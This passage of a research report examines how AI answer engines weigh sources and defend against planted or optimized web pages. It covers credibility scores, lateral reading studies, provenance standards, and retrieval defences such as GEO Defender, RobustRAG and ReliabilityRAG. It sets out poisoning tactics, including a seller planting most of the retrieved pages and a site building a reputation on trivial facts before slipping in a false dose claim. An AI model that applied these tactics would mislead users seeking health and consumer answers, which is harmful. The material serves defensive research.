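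where d is the squared distance between two pages. A page's credibility is 1 divided by its distance from the truth. Suppose a hospital's page and an agency's page are 2 apart, and a planted page is 5 from each of them. The hospital and the agency are then each 1 from the truth and the planted page is 4, for credibilities of 1, 1 and 0.25.

Including these scores in the prompt and combining several answers raised one small model's accuracy on a standard set of questions from 59.7% to 64.3%. The effect varied widely. Another model's accuracy rose from 48.8% to 70.3% on one set of questions but fell from 26.6% to 22.6% on another.

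The researchers acknowledge that their method can fail when more than half of the retrieved pages are unreliable. They consider this rare. That may be true for the encyclopedic questions they tested, but it is normal in a data void. If the agency's page in the example were a second planted page, close in meaning to the first, the planted pages would score 1 and the hospital 0.25. The system performed well when the researchers corrupted up to 80% of the pages that contained the right answer, but they did this by swapping a word in otherwise honest text, whereas planted pages can resemble one another throughout.

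### Five cases that a single score gets wrong

Each of these methods can give a website one number. Many of the mistakes described so far come from applying that number too widely.

The most important case is a respected site that hosts strangers' posts. Dong and colleagues prefer to score a single page, but if it has fewer than five facts, they combine it with other pages on the site that state the same kind of fact, and if necessary with the whole site. This is statistically sound for a site with one editor, but on a forum it gives the first post by someone planting content the average score of everyone else's posts. A better fallback would be the average for other new accounts on that forum, though the engine would need to know which account wrote each post. Expert lists can have the same problem. Science Feedback's *Consensus Credibility Scores* gives the highest possible score to every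 university in a ranking of the world's top 1,000, though a university's site may also host students' personal pages.

A source can also be reliable on only one subject. Twenty years of careful bicycle reviews are no evidence that a cycling magazine is reliable about melatonin. The hierarchy handles this better because it can keep a separate score for each kind of fact. But narrow categories soon have too little evidence to score. In Google's data, 74% of pages yielded fewer than five facts. When a source has no record on a subject, the engine should lean towards the average for comparable sites instead of assuming that the source's accuracy on other subjects carries over.

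The third case is a seller that ranks its own product first. The seller probably knows more about Ulvexa than anyone, but it would call Ulvexa the best sleep aid whether or not it was, so the claim has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

The same page can be excellent evidence for other claims. The seller has little reason to misstate its delivery charges, which customers will see anyway. A statement against the seller's interest deserves even more trust. Suppose the seller warns that Ulvexa is unsuitable for children under twelve. If the chance of it publishing that warning is, for illustration, 40% when the warning is true and 2% when it is false, the likelihood ratio is 20. An engine should therefore check, for each claim, whether the publisher would gain if people believed it, rather than discard the whole page.

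The second and third places in a seller's "best of" list are suspect too, because the company can choose rivals that make its own product look good. Undisclosed interests are harder to deal with, because the engine has to find out who owns a site or pays for an article. The engine's owner can also have an interest, as Baidu does when its assistant cites Baidu's own sites.

A planter can also build up a site's reputation in order to exploit it. For example, a planter might publish 999 correct but trivial facts about films and then one false claim about a safe dose. The site's accuracy would be 0.999. If there are ten possible wrong answers, its vote on the dose would weigh 9.2, more than the combined 7.4 of two honest sites with accuracies of 0.8. An engine can make this harder by ignoring trivial facts and by not counting a record on films towards medicine. It should also give recent claims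 more weight and restart the record when a site changes hands, so that the buyer of a respected address doesn't inherit its score. Separate scores for separate periods, like the ones Wikipedia's editors gave CNET, serve the same purpose.

Finally, a new site may be right. An engine that treats "unknown" as "unreliable" will be slow to find out. It can instead start every new site at a middling value and let evidence move it, for example with the formula

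estimated accuracy = (2 + correct claims) / (4 + claims checked)

A site with no record gets a score of 0.5, and one with six correct claims out of six gets 0.8. The engine should store the number of checks alongside the score so that it can tell the user whether a site scored 0.5 because it has no record or because it was often wrong over a thousand checks.

### Who should decide?

Somebody has to choose the starting values, the criteria and the list of known facts. The argument for using published ratings is that they make this choice visible. NewsGuard, for example, publishes its criteria and lets outlets dispute their scores. An engine that uses no ratings relies on the model's built-in preferences instead. The experiments with repeated tables showed that many models then favour the claim that appears most often, which gives an advantage to whoever plants the most pages.

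The argument against ratings is that they favour established sites. NewsGuard's *News Reliability Ratings* states that the company covers more than 35,000 sources, whose publishers account for over 95% of online engagement with news. A new local paper is probably not among them. Science Feedback's combined list covers 24,000 domains in more than 100 countries, still a tiny part of the web. Ratings also reflect where the raters live. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026), a study of how models judge news brands, describes Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings as contested and centred on the English-speaking world. NewsGuard also sells its ratings to AI companies, so it has a commercial interest in the problem its chatbot audits describe.

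The most heated objection is that the models are politically biased. For each US site, Yang and Menczer subtracted the experts' score from the model's score, then compared the results for left- and right-leaning sites. Seven of the nine models significantly favoured the left. Loru and colleagues found that, among outlets NewsGuard rated reliable, models more often misclassified right-leaning ones as unreliable.

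These results are evidence against letting models rate sources alone. Both studies use expert ratings as the standard, however, so they can't show whether the experts are fair. The models' real bias against right-leaning sites would be larger than the studies measured if the experts underrated those sites, and smaller if they overrated them.

Surveys of the public don't establish which sources are reliable either. In the data that Wenzel Neves and colleagues collected on 27 US outlets, Democrats' trust correlated at 0.72 with the experts' ratings, and independents' trust at 0.77. For Republicans the correlation was −0.47, although with so few outlets that figure was not statistically significant. Either Republicans or the experts may be judging the outlets badly, and trust data alone can't show which.

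Letting users choose their own raters would avoid imposing one view, but it could give people the answers they want to hear. Yang and Menczer found that all the models favoured right-leaning sites when told to answer as a Republican, and all but one favoured left-leaning sites when told to answer as a Democrat. Telling a model to answer as an independent brought its ratings closer to the experts'.

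Bhadani, Flammini and colleagues (2020) proposed rating a site by whether its readers have diverse political views, so that nobody has to judge the content. Nieman Lab reports that they compared this signal with NewsGuard's ratings for 3,765 news sites, using the browsing histories of 6,890 Americans. The signal avoids the argument about editors' politics, but it is little help in judging a supplement review. A new site would have no audience to measure, and people who plant sources might use fake visits to imitate a diverse audience.

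It would be fairer to test the raters against facts than against one another. Researchers could take checkable claims from left- and right-leaning outlets, remove the outlets' names, and have people of different politics verify them. If right-leaning outlets with a score of 60 were as accurate as left-leaning ones with a score of 80, the ratings would be biased as a measure of accuracy. People would still argue about the choice of claims, but both sides could inspect it.

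## What do professional fact-checkers do differently?

A reliability score only helps with a source that somebody has already scored. When professional fact-checkers come across a website they have never heard of, as they often do, they leave the page almost at once and look up what other people say about its publisher. *Lateral Reading* (Wineburg and McGrew, 2017) named this habit after the way fact-checkers open new tabs across the top of the browser instead of scrolling down the page.

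### Three groups of capable readers

Wineburg and McGrew, education researchers at Stanford, watched 45 people evaluate live websites while thinking aloud. Ten were fact-checkers at well-regarded organisations, ten were historians with doctorates and 25 were first-year Stanford students. All could leave a page and search the web.

In one task, participants had up to five minutes to evaluate each of two web pages about bullying. One came from the American Academy of Pediatrics, which has 64,000 members. The other came from the American College of Pediatricians, a group of perhaps 200 to 500 members that broke away in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. All ten fact-checkers judged the Academy's site more reliable. Five historians wouldn't choose between the two, and 15 of the 25 students preferred the College's site.

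The second task used an article on minimumwage.com, which argued that increasing American wages to Danish levels would raise food prices and reduce jobs. The site describes itself as a project of the Employment Policies Institute, a "nonprofit research organization". Neither the site nor the institute's own website mentions that a public relations firm, Berman and Company, created them both and lobbies for restaurants and hotels.

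In the third task, participants had five minutes to find out who had paid the legal costs of nine California pupils who sued over teachers' job protections. The answer was David Welch, a Silicon Valley entrepreneur.

| | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score for assessing the College's site (0 to 2) | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Average time before leaving the College's first page, among those who left | 32 s | 88 s | 100 s |
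| Found the public relations firm | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 25 |
| Average time to find it, among those who did | 3 min 25 s | 6 min | 6 min 59 s |
| Average time to identify who paid for the lawsuit | 2 min 8 s | 2 min 1 s | 1 min 42 s |
| Average quality of that answer and its sources (0 to 4) | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |

The students were fastest on the lawsuit, but many relied on doubtful sources. One took Welch's name from a teachers' union campaign site within 34 seconds and never commented on who ran it. A fact-checker took 16 seconds longer. She spent nearly 20 seconds reading the search results before opening any, and skipped the first three because Welch's own organisation was behind them. Wineburg and McGrew call this "click restraint". She then found Welch's name on Wikipedia and confirmed it in the *Washington Post*.

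### Why careful reading misled them

Most of the historians examined the College's page closely, as they would a document in an archive. They noticed its scientific abstract, its medical author and its official-looking logo. Seven of the ten commented on its references, several of which were to respected journals. One historian never left the page and found it fairly reliable because an expert had written it and cited other experts.

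The College controlled all of these features. References and a sober layout are weak evidence either way, because a trustworthy organisation would probably include them and so would an untrustworthy one that wanted to look respectable.

Reading other sites also helped the fact-checkers understand the original page. One left the College's article after eight seconds, read about the organisation on Wikipedia and returned a little over a minute later. He then noticed the advice that "no group should be singled out" in programmes against bullying and recognised it as a possible objection to protecting gay pupils. He said he would never have known this from the article alone.

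The study was small, and two of its tasks used sites whose appearance hid an agenda, the kind of site where lateral reading helps most. The fact-checkers also knew more about news outlets and search engines than the other participants, so lateral reading may not explain all of their success. The first two tasks measured what participants learned about the publishers, not whether the articles were right, and a restaurant lobby can be correct about the effects of a minimum wage.

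### Can people learn the habit?

Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Improving college students’ fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction*, tested a short course in lateral reading at a large public university in the United States. Instructors taught it to 136 first-year students over six class sessions, while 94 others took the usual civics lessons. Afterwards, each student judged four pieces of online content. Students who had taken the course read laterally and reached the right verdict on an average of only 1.07 of the four, but the others averaged 0.03. After adjustment for homework and other differences, the odds of a higher score on a problem were 5.7 times as high for students who had taken the course.

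A trial with about 500 high school pupils had a similar result. Andrews (2022), in *It doesn’t take long to learn how to spot misinformation online*, reports that six 50-minute lessons doubled their scores on a test of spotting dubious websites, but only to half of the available points.

*Judging a text by its author* (Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner, 2025) combined 64 controlled studies of ways to teach people to assess sources. The average effect was 0.42 standard deviations, and for lateral reading it was 0.55. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.55 means the average person who was taught lateral reading did better than about 71% of those who weren't. Results varied so much that another lateral reading course could plausibly have an effect anywhere from −0.34 to 1.44. Across all teaching methods, lessons changed how people searched (0.51) more than how well they judged credibility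 (0.29).

### When searching backfires

Searching can also make people more likely to believe something false. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) reports five experiments in which Americans judged popular news articles, mostly within two or three days of publication. Professional fact-checkers rated the same articles, and their most common verdict served as the right answer. The table shows how searching changed the share of evaluations in which participants rated a false or misleading article as true.

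| Experiment | Comparison | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People encouraged to search and people who were not | +5.7 |
| 2 | The same people before and after searching | +7.1 |
| 3 | As in 2, with the same articles several months later | +6.6 |
| 4 | As in 2, with articles about COVID-19 | +6.7 |
| 5 | People required to search Google and people who were not | +10.7 |

In the second experiment, 17.6% of those who had correctly rejected an article changed their answer to "true" after searching. Only 5.8% of those who had wrongly believed it changed to "false".

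A browser extension in the fifth experiment recorded what Google showed people. When they searched about a false article, 38% saw at least one site that NewsGuard rated unreliable, compared with 15% for true articles. Belief in false articles was higher among people who saw a substantial share of unreliable sites than among those who hadn't searched. People who saw only highly rated sites believed false articles about as much as those who hadn't searched. People chose their own search terms, so the groups who saw different results may have differed in other ways, and this comparison can't prove that the results changed their minds.

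The wording of the search seems to have mattered a great deal. About 9% of searches consisted of the article's headline or web address, and 77% of those returned an unreliable site, compared with 21% of the others. An unusual phrase can lead to a data void. For an article that warned of an "engineered famine", searches that included the word "engineered" returned an unreliable site 63% of the time, while searches for "famine" without it never did.

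Searching also increased belief in true articles in some of the experiments, by 15 points in the fifth. People may have treated any similar coverage as confirmation. The fact-checkers often disagreed about which articles were false. When the researchers kept only the clearer cases, searching still increased belief, but two of four results lost statistical significance. A smaller study, *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, found the opposite. After 104 people searched for information about misleading videos they had watched, their average rating of the videos' credibility fell from 2.2 to 1.9. More rebuttals of those videos may have been available, but the study doesn't establish why the results differ.

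These findings are compatible with the fact-checkers' success. Aslett and colleagues gave people only limited guidance on how to search, and someone who pastes in a headline will mostly find pages that repeat it. The fact-checkers searched for the publisher's name and chose carefully among the results. In a German trial of 2,666 adults (*Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions*, published in July 2026), some people learned to investigate the source and others to search for the claim. Neither method backfired. Investigating the source reduced trust in untrustworthy outlets, while searching for the claim increased trust in trustworthy ones. The gains were small, and after two weeks neither group differed detectably from people who had learned neither method.

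An answer engine should vary the wording of its searches, because a user's question may contain a planted page's vocabulary. If a user asks about an "engineered famine", the engine should also search for ordinary terms such as "food shortages".

### Following a claim to its origin

Fact-checkers also trace a claim from the page that repeats it back to whoever first made it and the evidence they had. Wineburg and McGrew cite a 2010 school textbook that said thousands of African Americans had fought for the Confederacy, including two battalions under Stonewall Jackson. When the *Washington Post* asked the author for her sources, she said she had done her research on the internet. One source was the website of the Sons of Confederate Veterans, a group that honours Confederate soldiers.

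The original documents contradict the claim. Jackson died in May 1863, and the only Confederate order on drafting Black soldiers came less than three weeks before Robert E. Lee's surrender in 1865. A reader who compared the textbook with websites that agreed with it might never have discovered this.

Tracing a claim to its source can also recover details that were lost as people repeated it. Suppose a newspaper reports that melatonin is safe for children and links to a health site, which links to a hospital's press release about a study. The study followed 40 teenagers for four weeks. Nobody in this chain has lied, but the study is weak evidence that melatonin is safe for a six-year-old who takes it every night.

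Schools now teach this skill too. The course that Brodsky and colleagues tested tells students to "find the original", such as the first version of a photograph. CTRL-F, a Canadian programme, also teaches pupils to trace information to its original context. *Instruction Increases Canadian Students' Preference for and Use of Lateral Reading Strategies*, by Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues, reports a study in which 2,278 pupils completed the programme.

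The best source depends on the question. One historian in the Stanford study spent nearly three minutes of the lawsuit task reading the court brief, an original document that did not mention who was paying the lawyers. A newspaper report was the better source for that question.

### The same steps for an engine

Lateral reading is harder with an answer engine. As *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out, the same assistant may make a claim, name the authority behind it and describe the evidence. The user then has no separate page to investigate, so the engine has to do more of the checking.

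Suppose the parent's question about Ulvexa brings up a page from the "Institute for Childhood Rest", also fictitious, which says the product is safe for six-year-olds. The engine could check the page in five steps.

1. Identify the publisher. The engine looks for the organisation or person responsible for the page. On a forum, that is the account that wrote the post, not the company that runs the site.
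2. Search for independent accounts of the publisher. It searches for the institute by name and sets aside pages that the institute or its partners wrote. The institute's own "About" page can say who it claims to be but can't confirm it.
3. Find the original evidence. If the page mentions a study, the engine opens the study and checks which children took part, what dose they took and what the researchers measured.
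4. Look for a motive. Company records or news reports might show that Ulvexa's seller funds the institute. The institute's word would then count for no more than the seller's.
5. Stop when the origin is settled. If every page leads back to the seller and there is no study, reading twenty more pages that repeat the claim won't add anything.

The engine may find nothing at step 2, since new and local organisations often have little written about them. It should then record that it found no independent account, and should not use the institute's description of itself instead. Step 5 also needs a limit on time or searches, because some trails end at a dead link or a page that names no source.

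### Can language models do this?

*LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) tests whether models notice that several pages depend on one weak source. It includes 100 such scenarios about invented subjects, each with five pages. In one, every page says Veramoor was founded in 1204, but the citations all lead back to an anonymous forum post whose author admits to guessing. In 96 matching scenarios, at least two independent original records support the same kind of claim. A good model should present the claim as established only when it has that independent support. These are the results for six of the twelve models.

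| Model | Weak claims presented as established | Well-supported claims presented as established |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 79% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 96% |

Claude Haiku and Sonnet apparently did well by responding to signs of weakness in the original page, such as its admission of guessing. When the researchers wrote all the pages in the same neutral style, so that only the citations showed a common origin, both models presented most of the weakly supported claims as established. Only GPT-5.5, o3 and Claude Opus clearly distinguished one shared origin from two independent ones. This distinction matters for planted content because a seller won't admit to guessing.

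Models can recognise that a source is weak and then ignore that weakness when they write, as they do with observers' track records. Asked directly, GPT-4o assessed 97 of the 100 weak cases correctly. But when the next step received only GPT-4o's written summary, 76 of the 100 answers presented the claim as established. Attaching GPT-4o's verdict to the summary reduced that number to three. A diagram of the citations was much less useful than a verdict. The worst-performing model still presented the claim as established in 22 of 30 cases when given the diagram, compared with none when given the verdict.

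An engine could therefore have a capable model check the origin once and pass its verdict to a cheaper model that writes the answer. When given correct verdicts, four inexpensive OpenAI models handled all 400 weak cases and all 384 well-supported ones properly. They would presumably follow a wrong verdict just as readily. The test pages also showed their citations, which planted posts usually won't do.

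Investigating an unfamiliar publisher is harder. In *MEDIAREF*, Nichols, Schlichtkrull and Ousidhoum (2026) asked eight models to write background checks on 200 news outlets, covering topics such as ownership, funding and past errors. They compared the results with checks by volunteers at Media Bias/Fact Check. With access to 21,921 web documents, the models reproduced only 25% to 30% of the facts in the volunteers' checks and contradicted 5% to 10% of them. The models did only slightly better with the documents than from memory.

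The first figure could understate a model's performance, because the model may have included other useful facts that the volunteers left out. But the researchers had stocked the collection with pages that the volunteers cited, and an engine searching the open web wouldn't have those pages picked out for it.

The method also takes many searches and revisions. Building the collection took five Google searches per outlet, through a paid service. To write one check, the system ran six searches of the collection, took up to 30 documents from each and revised its draft after every useful passage, which could mean up to 180 revisions for one publisher. With the documents, GPT-5 mini's average check grew from 324 to 683 tokens (words or parts of words), but the share of facts it reproduced rose only from 24.8% to 27.8%.

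An engine can reduce this work by storing the result of each publisher check, updating it occasionally, and investigating only the publishers its answer depends on. It can also start with existing ratings. The fact-checking system in *Towards Robust Fact-Checking* (2025) looks up a publisher's Media Bias/Fact Check rating before using its evidence. This is quick but doesn't help with unrated sites, where lateral reading would be most valuable.

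Answer engines could also help readers investigate instead of deciding for them. *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* (2026) describes DRAGUN, a 2025 competition in which systems took a news article and produced questions a careful reader should ask, plus a background report with citations. *From Questions to Trust Reports* (Alwasiak, 2026) describes an entry that found more relevant pages from more trustworthy sites when one model reasoned about what to search for and a second model reranked the results. Its questions were only of moderate quality.

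### Signed files and fact-check labels

Two technical standards can save an engine some of this work. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Microsoft and other companies founded in 2021, publishes one of them, for attaching a signed record to a photograph, video or other file. The record can state which camera or program produced the file, when, and what edits followed. Software can check who signed the record and whether anyone has changed the file since.

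A credential establishes where a file came from, provided that the signer is trustworthy, but not whether the claims people make about the file are true. In one problem, Brodsky and colleagues gave students a photograph posted as evidence of mutated flowers near the Fukushima nuclear plant. A credential might have confirmed the date and the camera, but it couldn't have shown whether radiation deformed the flowers. A missing credential means little, because most files have never had one and many websites remove them from uploaded files. The standard is also used mainly for images, video and audio, so it's currently little help in judging an ordinary forum post about a supplement.

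ClaimReview is a standard format for fact-checks. A fact-checker adds code to a web page, and the code states which claim was examined, who made it and what the verdict was. An engine can then find the verdict without interpreting the whole article. In June 2025, Google announced that it would stop showing labels based on this code in its search results, but other systems can still read the code.

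The label shows the page publisher's verdict on a claim. Anyone can add the code to a page, so the engine still has to investigate the publisher as it would any other. It also has to check that the publisher reviewed the same claim the engine is assessing, since a verdict that melatonin is not "safe at any dose" doesn't settle whether a small dose is safe. Aslett and colleagues note that fact-checkers never examine most false stories, so the lack of a label is no evidence that a claim is true.

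## Which defences work against deliberate planting?

A planted page affects an answer only if the engine retrieves it, ranks it among the pages the model reads, and relies on it. Researchers have proposed defences for each step. Their results are hard to compare, partly because most tests use a fixed attack, whereas real planters change their methods. Most tests also use stored collections of pages. On the live web, nobody knows for certain which pages are planted, so a defence's mistakes are hard to count.

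### Removing sources

The simplest defence is to block sites where anyone can post. Zhang and colleagues tried this with Co-STORM, one of the research agents they had attacked. They blocked eight sites, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, and compared the agent's reports on 176 questions with and without the block.

Blocking these sites stops any attack that depends on them, so the main question is how much it worsens the reports. With the sites blocked, Co-STORM retrieved 10.2 pages per question instead of 12.5 and didn't search for replacements. The average grade a language model gave the reports fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, which doesn't fully support the claim in the paper's abstract that blocking degrades them. But the researchers warn that the grades mostly reflect how well the reports are written, so a report on cancelling a subscription could lose the advice of people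 who had recently done it and still score well.

The block does nothing about planted pages on other sites, such as those in the New York University Abu Dhabi experiment on data voids. It also removes a children's hospital's YouTube videos along with a seller's. It would make more sense for subjects such as drug doses, where health agencies and hospitals have already published plenty, than for subjects where customers know things that no institution has written down.

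### Screening pages and answers

Screening pages one by one would spare honest posts if an engine could tell them apart from planted ones. A common filter removes text with high perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts the text, and it works against attacks that use garbled strings of words. Zhang and colleagues compared 300 search extracts containing their promotional text with 300 ordinary extracts of the same length. The altered extracts had lower perplexity on average, because the added text was more fluent than most forum posts. The filter would therefore remove honest posts first. Reversing it to remove low-perplexity text wouldn't help much. Given one altered and one ordinary extract, the three versions they tried would pick the altered one 62% to 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

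An engine could instead use a language model to judge each page. The researchers didn't estimate how accurate this would be, but they estimated that checking only user-generated pages would add 7% to 11% to the agents' language model calls, and checking every page would add 33% to 61%. A small dedicated classifier would need less computation, but training it would require labelled examples of planted posts, which the researchers say don't exist. It would also discard some honest posts that happen to praise a product.

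Checking the finished report is no easier. The manipulated reports scored an average of 0.86 to 0.89 out of 1 for similarity to clean reports on the same questions. Clean reports on different questions about the same topic averaged only 0.72 to 0.80 when compared with one another. Comparing two clean reports on the same question would have been fairer. Still, when an attack adds only one sentence, a check of overall similarity has little change to detect. One manipulated report on Mexican restaurants in Austin still recommended real restaurants but added an invented one. An engine under attack also wouldn't have a clean report to compare with.

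### Detecting optimized text

In *GEO-Flag*, Chu, Leng and colleagues (2026) tried to detect whether someone has rewritten a page to suit answer engines. They collected 3,200 pages. The honest ones were human-written pages from before October 2022, copies of those pages with the grammar polished by a language model, and new AI-written articles based on the same facts. The rest had been rewritten with eight kinds of generative engine optimization (GEO), one of them done by people.

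Several existing detectors had good overall scores but seemed to mistake AI writing for optimization. Pangram, a commercial detector of AI text, was among the best overall, but the published error rates imply that it wrongly flagged about 81% of honest AI-written pages and 4% of honest human-written pages. Asking a general-purpose model didn't work well either. Gemini 3.5 Flash caught 99% of the pages rewritten with the most blatant method but only 4% of the pages that people had optimized.

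The researchers then trained a detector on pairs of pages. It gives each page a score, z, and training minimises

classification error + average of max(0, 2 − (z(optimized) − z(original))) + average of |z(polished) − z(original)|

The second term penalises the detector unless optimising a page raises the page's score by at least 2. The third penalises it whenever polishing alone changes the score. This raised the detector's F1 from 0.862 to 0.944. F1 combines the share of optimised pages the detector catches with the share of its flags that are correct. The gap in false-alarm rates between honest AI-written and human-written pages shrank from 26 percentage points to 11.

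In July 2026, the team ran the detector on 10,095 live pages that Google or Gemini had returned for 1,000 real searches. It flagged 8.9% of them, including 11 of 54 Amazon pages but none of 613 Wikipedia pages. Nobody knows how many of these flags are right. In a separate test on pages already known to be optimized or honest, the detector caught 89% of the optimized pages and wrongly flagged three of the 281 honest ones. If it did equally well on the live pages, about nine in ten flags would be right. But if it wrongly flagged 5% of honest live pages, more than half would be wrong. This higher error rate is possible because the honest pages in the separate test all dated from before October 2022, when there was far less AI writing on the web.

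The team also checked the sources that the flagged pages cited, and rated 69% of the citations as hard to verify. They didn't check the citations on unflagged pages, so the 69% figure can't show that optimized pages cite worse sources than other pages.

Chu and colleagues advise against automatically blocking flagged pages, since optimization isn't inherently malicious. A hospital that rewrote its melatonin page to suit answer engines might be flagged too. Some of the training pages were written to hide the usual signs of optimization, but the researchers didn't test an attacker who revises a page until the detector no longer flags it.

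A planter may not even need to optimize the page, since doing so made no detectable difference in the data void experiment.

### Demoting optimized pages

*When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) addresses a kind of page that fact-checking can't catch. Suppose a supplement shop has an accurate page about melatonin doses, and someone rewrites it with more statistics, more citations and a more authoritative tone, without changing any facts. An engine may now cite the shop instead of a hospital, and anyone who follows the link arrives at the shop. A filter that penalised statistics and citations wouldn't help, because the hospital's page has them too.

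Their system, GEO Defender, ranks such pages lower and gives the model written guidance on how to treat any that remain. For the ranking, the researchers started with an ordinary reranker and trained a small addition to it. Each training example contained an original page, its rewritten version and another honest page on the same question. The reranker's scores for the ten candidate pages convert into shares that add up to 1, and the system calculates

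correction = ln(page's share with the addition / page's share without it)

If the addition cuts a rewritten page's share from 0.30 to 0.10, the correction is ln(1/3), or about −1.1. Training pushes both honest pages' corrections above the rewritten page's. It also penalises any difference between the honest pages' corrections, so the reranker can't succeed by promoting only one of them. The five highest-ranked pages then go to the model that writes the answer.

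The written guidance is a library of entries for models that an engine's designers can't retrain, such as those they rent from another company. Each entry covers warning signs, signs that a page is sound despite them, when the entry applies, and whether the model should use the page normally, keep it as a fallback or ignore it. The library starts empty. Another model compares successful practice answers with ones that relied on a rewritten page or neglected honest pages, then proposes changes to the entries. After 36 practice cases, the researchers stopped changing the library and included it in every prompt.

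The test of GEO Defender covered 616 cases. In each, one of the ten candidate pages had been rewritten with one of seven GEO methods, four of which were not used in training. The table gives averages for five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The last column compares the answers' total use of honest pages with that of undefended answers to the same questions before any page was rewritten.

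| Defence | Answers that used the rewritten page | Use of honest pages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.32% | 87.80% |
| Perplexity filter | 50.03% | 87.74% |
| Fixed warning about manipulated sources | 46.98% | 83.31% |
| GEO Defender | 6.20% | 94.12% |

The 94.12% is a ratio of totals, so it doesn't mean 94.12% of the honest pages kept their place. For two models the ratio was above 100%, because the defended answers used more honest pages than the answers they were compared with.

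The two parts of the system, the reranker and the guidance, differ in how much they reduce the use of honest pages. With GPT-5.5, the reranker alone cut the use of rewritten pages from 45% to 10% and kept the use of honest pages at 99%. The guidance alone did about as well against rewritten pages, but the use of honest pages fell to 78%. Together they cut the use of rewritten pages to 5%, with the use of honest pages at 87%. Developers concerned about losing honest sources might reasonably prefer the reranker alone.

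The table does not show whether optimizing a page loses it citations it would otherwise have earned. A rate as low as 6.20% may mean that it does, because each rewritten page began as an ordinary search result, and some answers would presumably have used the original. Such a loss would discourage manipulation, but it would also hurt a hospital that followed the same advice in good faith.

None of the seven methods was designed to evade GEO Defender, whose code is public. The tests also used stored search results with one rewritten page among ten, whereas a commercial network can supply several. The result is good evidence that the system handles existing rewriting methods, including some it hadn't seen, but it provides little evidence of how the system would perform against a planter who studies it first.

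### Limiting any one page's influence

Another approach is to accept that some planted pages will get through and limit what each can do. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, which does this by having the model read the pages separately, or in small groups, and then combining the answers. A planted page can change only the answer from its own group.

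The simplest way to combine answers is a vote. Suppose an engine reads ten pages one at a time to find out whether parents should consult a doctor before giving a six-year-old melatonin. Seven pages say yes, two say no, and one doesn't address the question and abstains. Replacing a page can take one vote from the winning side and give one to the other, which reduces the margin by at most two. The result is therefore safe whenever

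votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up > 2 × number of pages replaced

The vote here is 7 to 2, a margin of 5. Each replaced page can reduce the margin by at most 2, so replacing two pages leaves the vote at 5 to 4 at worst, but replacing three could reverse it to 4 to 5. This holds however persuasive the planted pages are, and even if their author knows exactly how the engine works, because each page has only one vote.

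Most questions need more than a yes or no, so one version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from each separate answer, counts each keyword once per answer, and has the model write a final answer from the most common ones. On a set of questions about the news, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly when there was no attack. For 38% of the questions, the answer would provably stay correct whatever an attacker wrote. RobustRAG may also answer many of the other questions correctly under real attacks, but without a guarantee. The evaluation focused on small numbers of planted pages, such as one in ten.

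Reducing pages to keywords loses detail that matters in longer answers. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) keeps whole pages instead. One model answers the question from each page separately, and a second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The system then finds the largest group of pages whose answers don't contradict one another, preferring higher-ranked pages if there is a tie. The first model writes the final answer from all the pages in that group.

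The table shows results for GPT-4o mini when given ten pages, one of which the researchers attacked. The first three columns give the percentage of short factual questions answered correctly, and the last three give a score out of 100 for written biographies.

| Defence | Questions, no attack | Questions, top page attacked | Questions, bottom page attacked | Biographies, no attack | Biographies, top page attacked | Biographies, bottom page attacked |
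|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.6 | 31.2 | 41.0 | 81.0 | 65.6 | 9.8 |
| RobustRAG | 60.4 | 57.6 | 59.4 | 61.2 | 60.4 | 61.4 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 66.0 | 59.6 | 65.4 | 80.1 | 77.9 | 79.0 |

When there was no attack, ReliabilityRAG reduced answer quality very little, whereas RobustRAG made biographies much worse. The attacks tested were prompt injections, but the researchers report similar trends for pages that made false statements. The tests used standard question sets, not the live web.

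ReliabilityRAG's guarantee applies when an attacker controls no more than a fifth of the pages and the contradiction checker makes few errors. Even then, the method may miss some planted pages, and the chance of excluding them all approaches 100% only as the number of pages grows. With a perfect checker, the method would work as long as fewer than half the pages were planted.

The two teams disagree about whether to trust search rankings. Shen and colleagues argue that planting a page near the top is difficult because search engines have spent more than two decades fighting spam. Xiang and colleagues assume an attacker can manipulate rankings. Experience with purchased posts in China supports this more cautious view, since an answer engine cited one within about an hour.

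Looking for contradictions also misses some planted content. A page that recommends an invented restaurant doesn't contradict pages that recommend real ones, so it can join the largest group. The method may also discard legitimate pages. If two hospitals give stricter advice on melatonin than seven others, it may discard the two hospitals' pages just as it would a seller's.

All of these methods fail when most of the pages are planted. Suppose an engine finds ten pages about Ulvexa, the invented supplement. The seller wrote eight of them, which all call it safe for children. One independent page says it isn't safe, and the tenth page doesn't address the question. The vote is 8 to 1. The margin of 7 is more than 2 × 3, so replacing any three pages, even with honest ones, wouldn't change the result. Because the rule measures how stable a result is, not whether it is true, it protects the seller's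 claim from correction.

Xiang and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They argue that useful honest pages have to outnumber malicious ones, since otherwise even a person couldn't answer accurately from the pages alone. An honest majority isn't enough if many of its pages don't address the question. Newer methods have the same weakness. *PRA-RAG* (2026) compares combinations of pages and looks for a point central to most of them, and *RAGSentinel* (2026) assumes an honest majority and estimates its consensus.

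Giving one vote to each independent publisher, instead of each page, would help. The vote on Ulvexa would then be 1 to 1, and the engine would have no majority to report. But the engine would first have to detect that the eight pages have the same author.

### What happens when the attacker adapts

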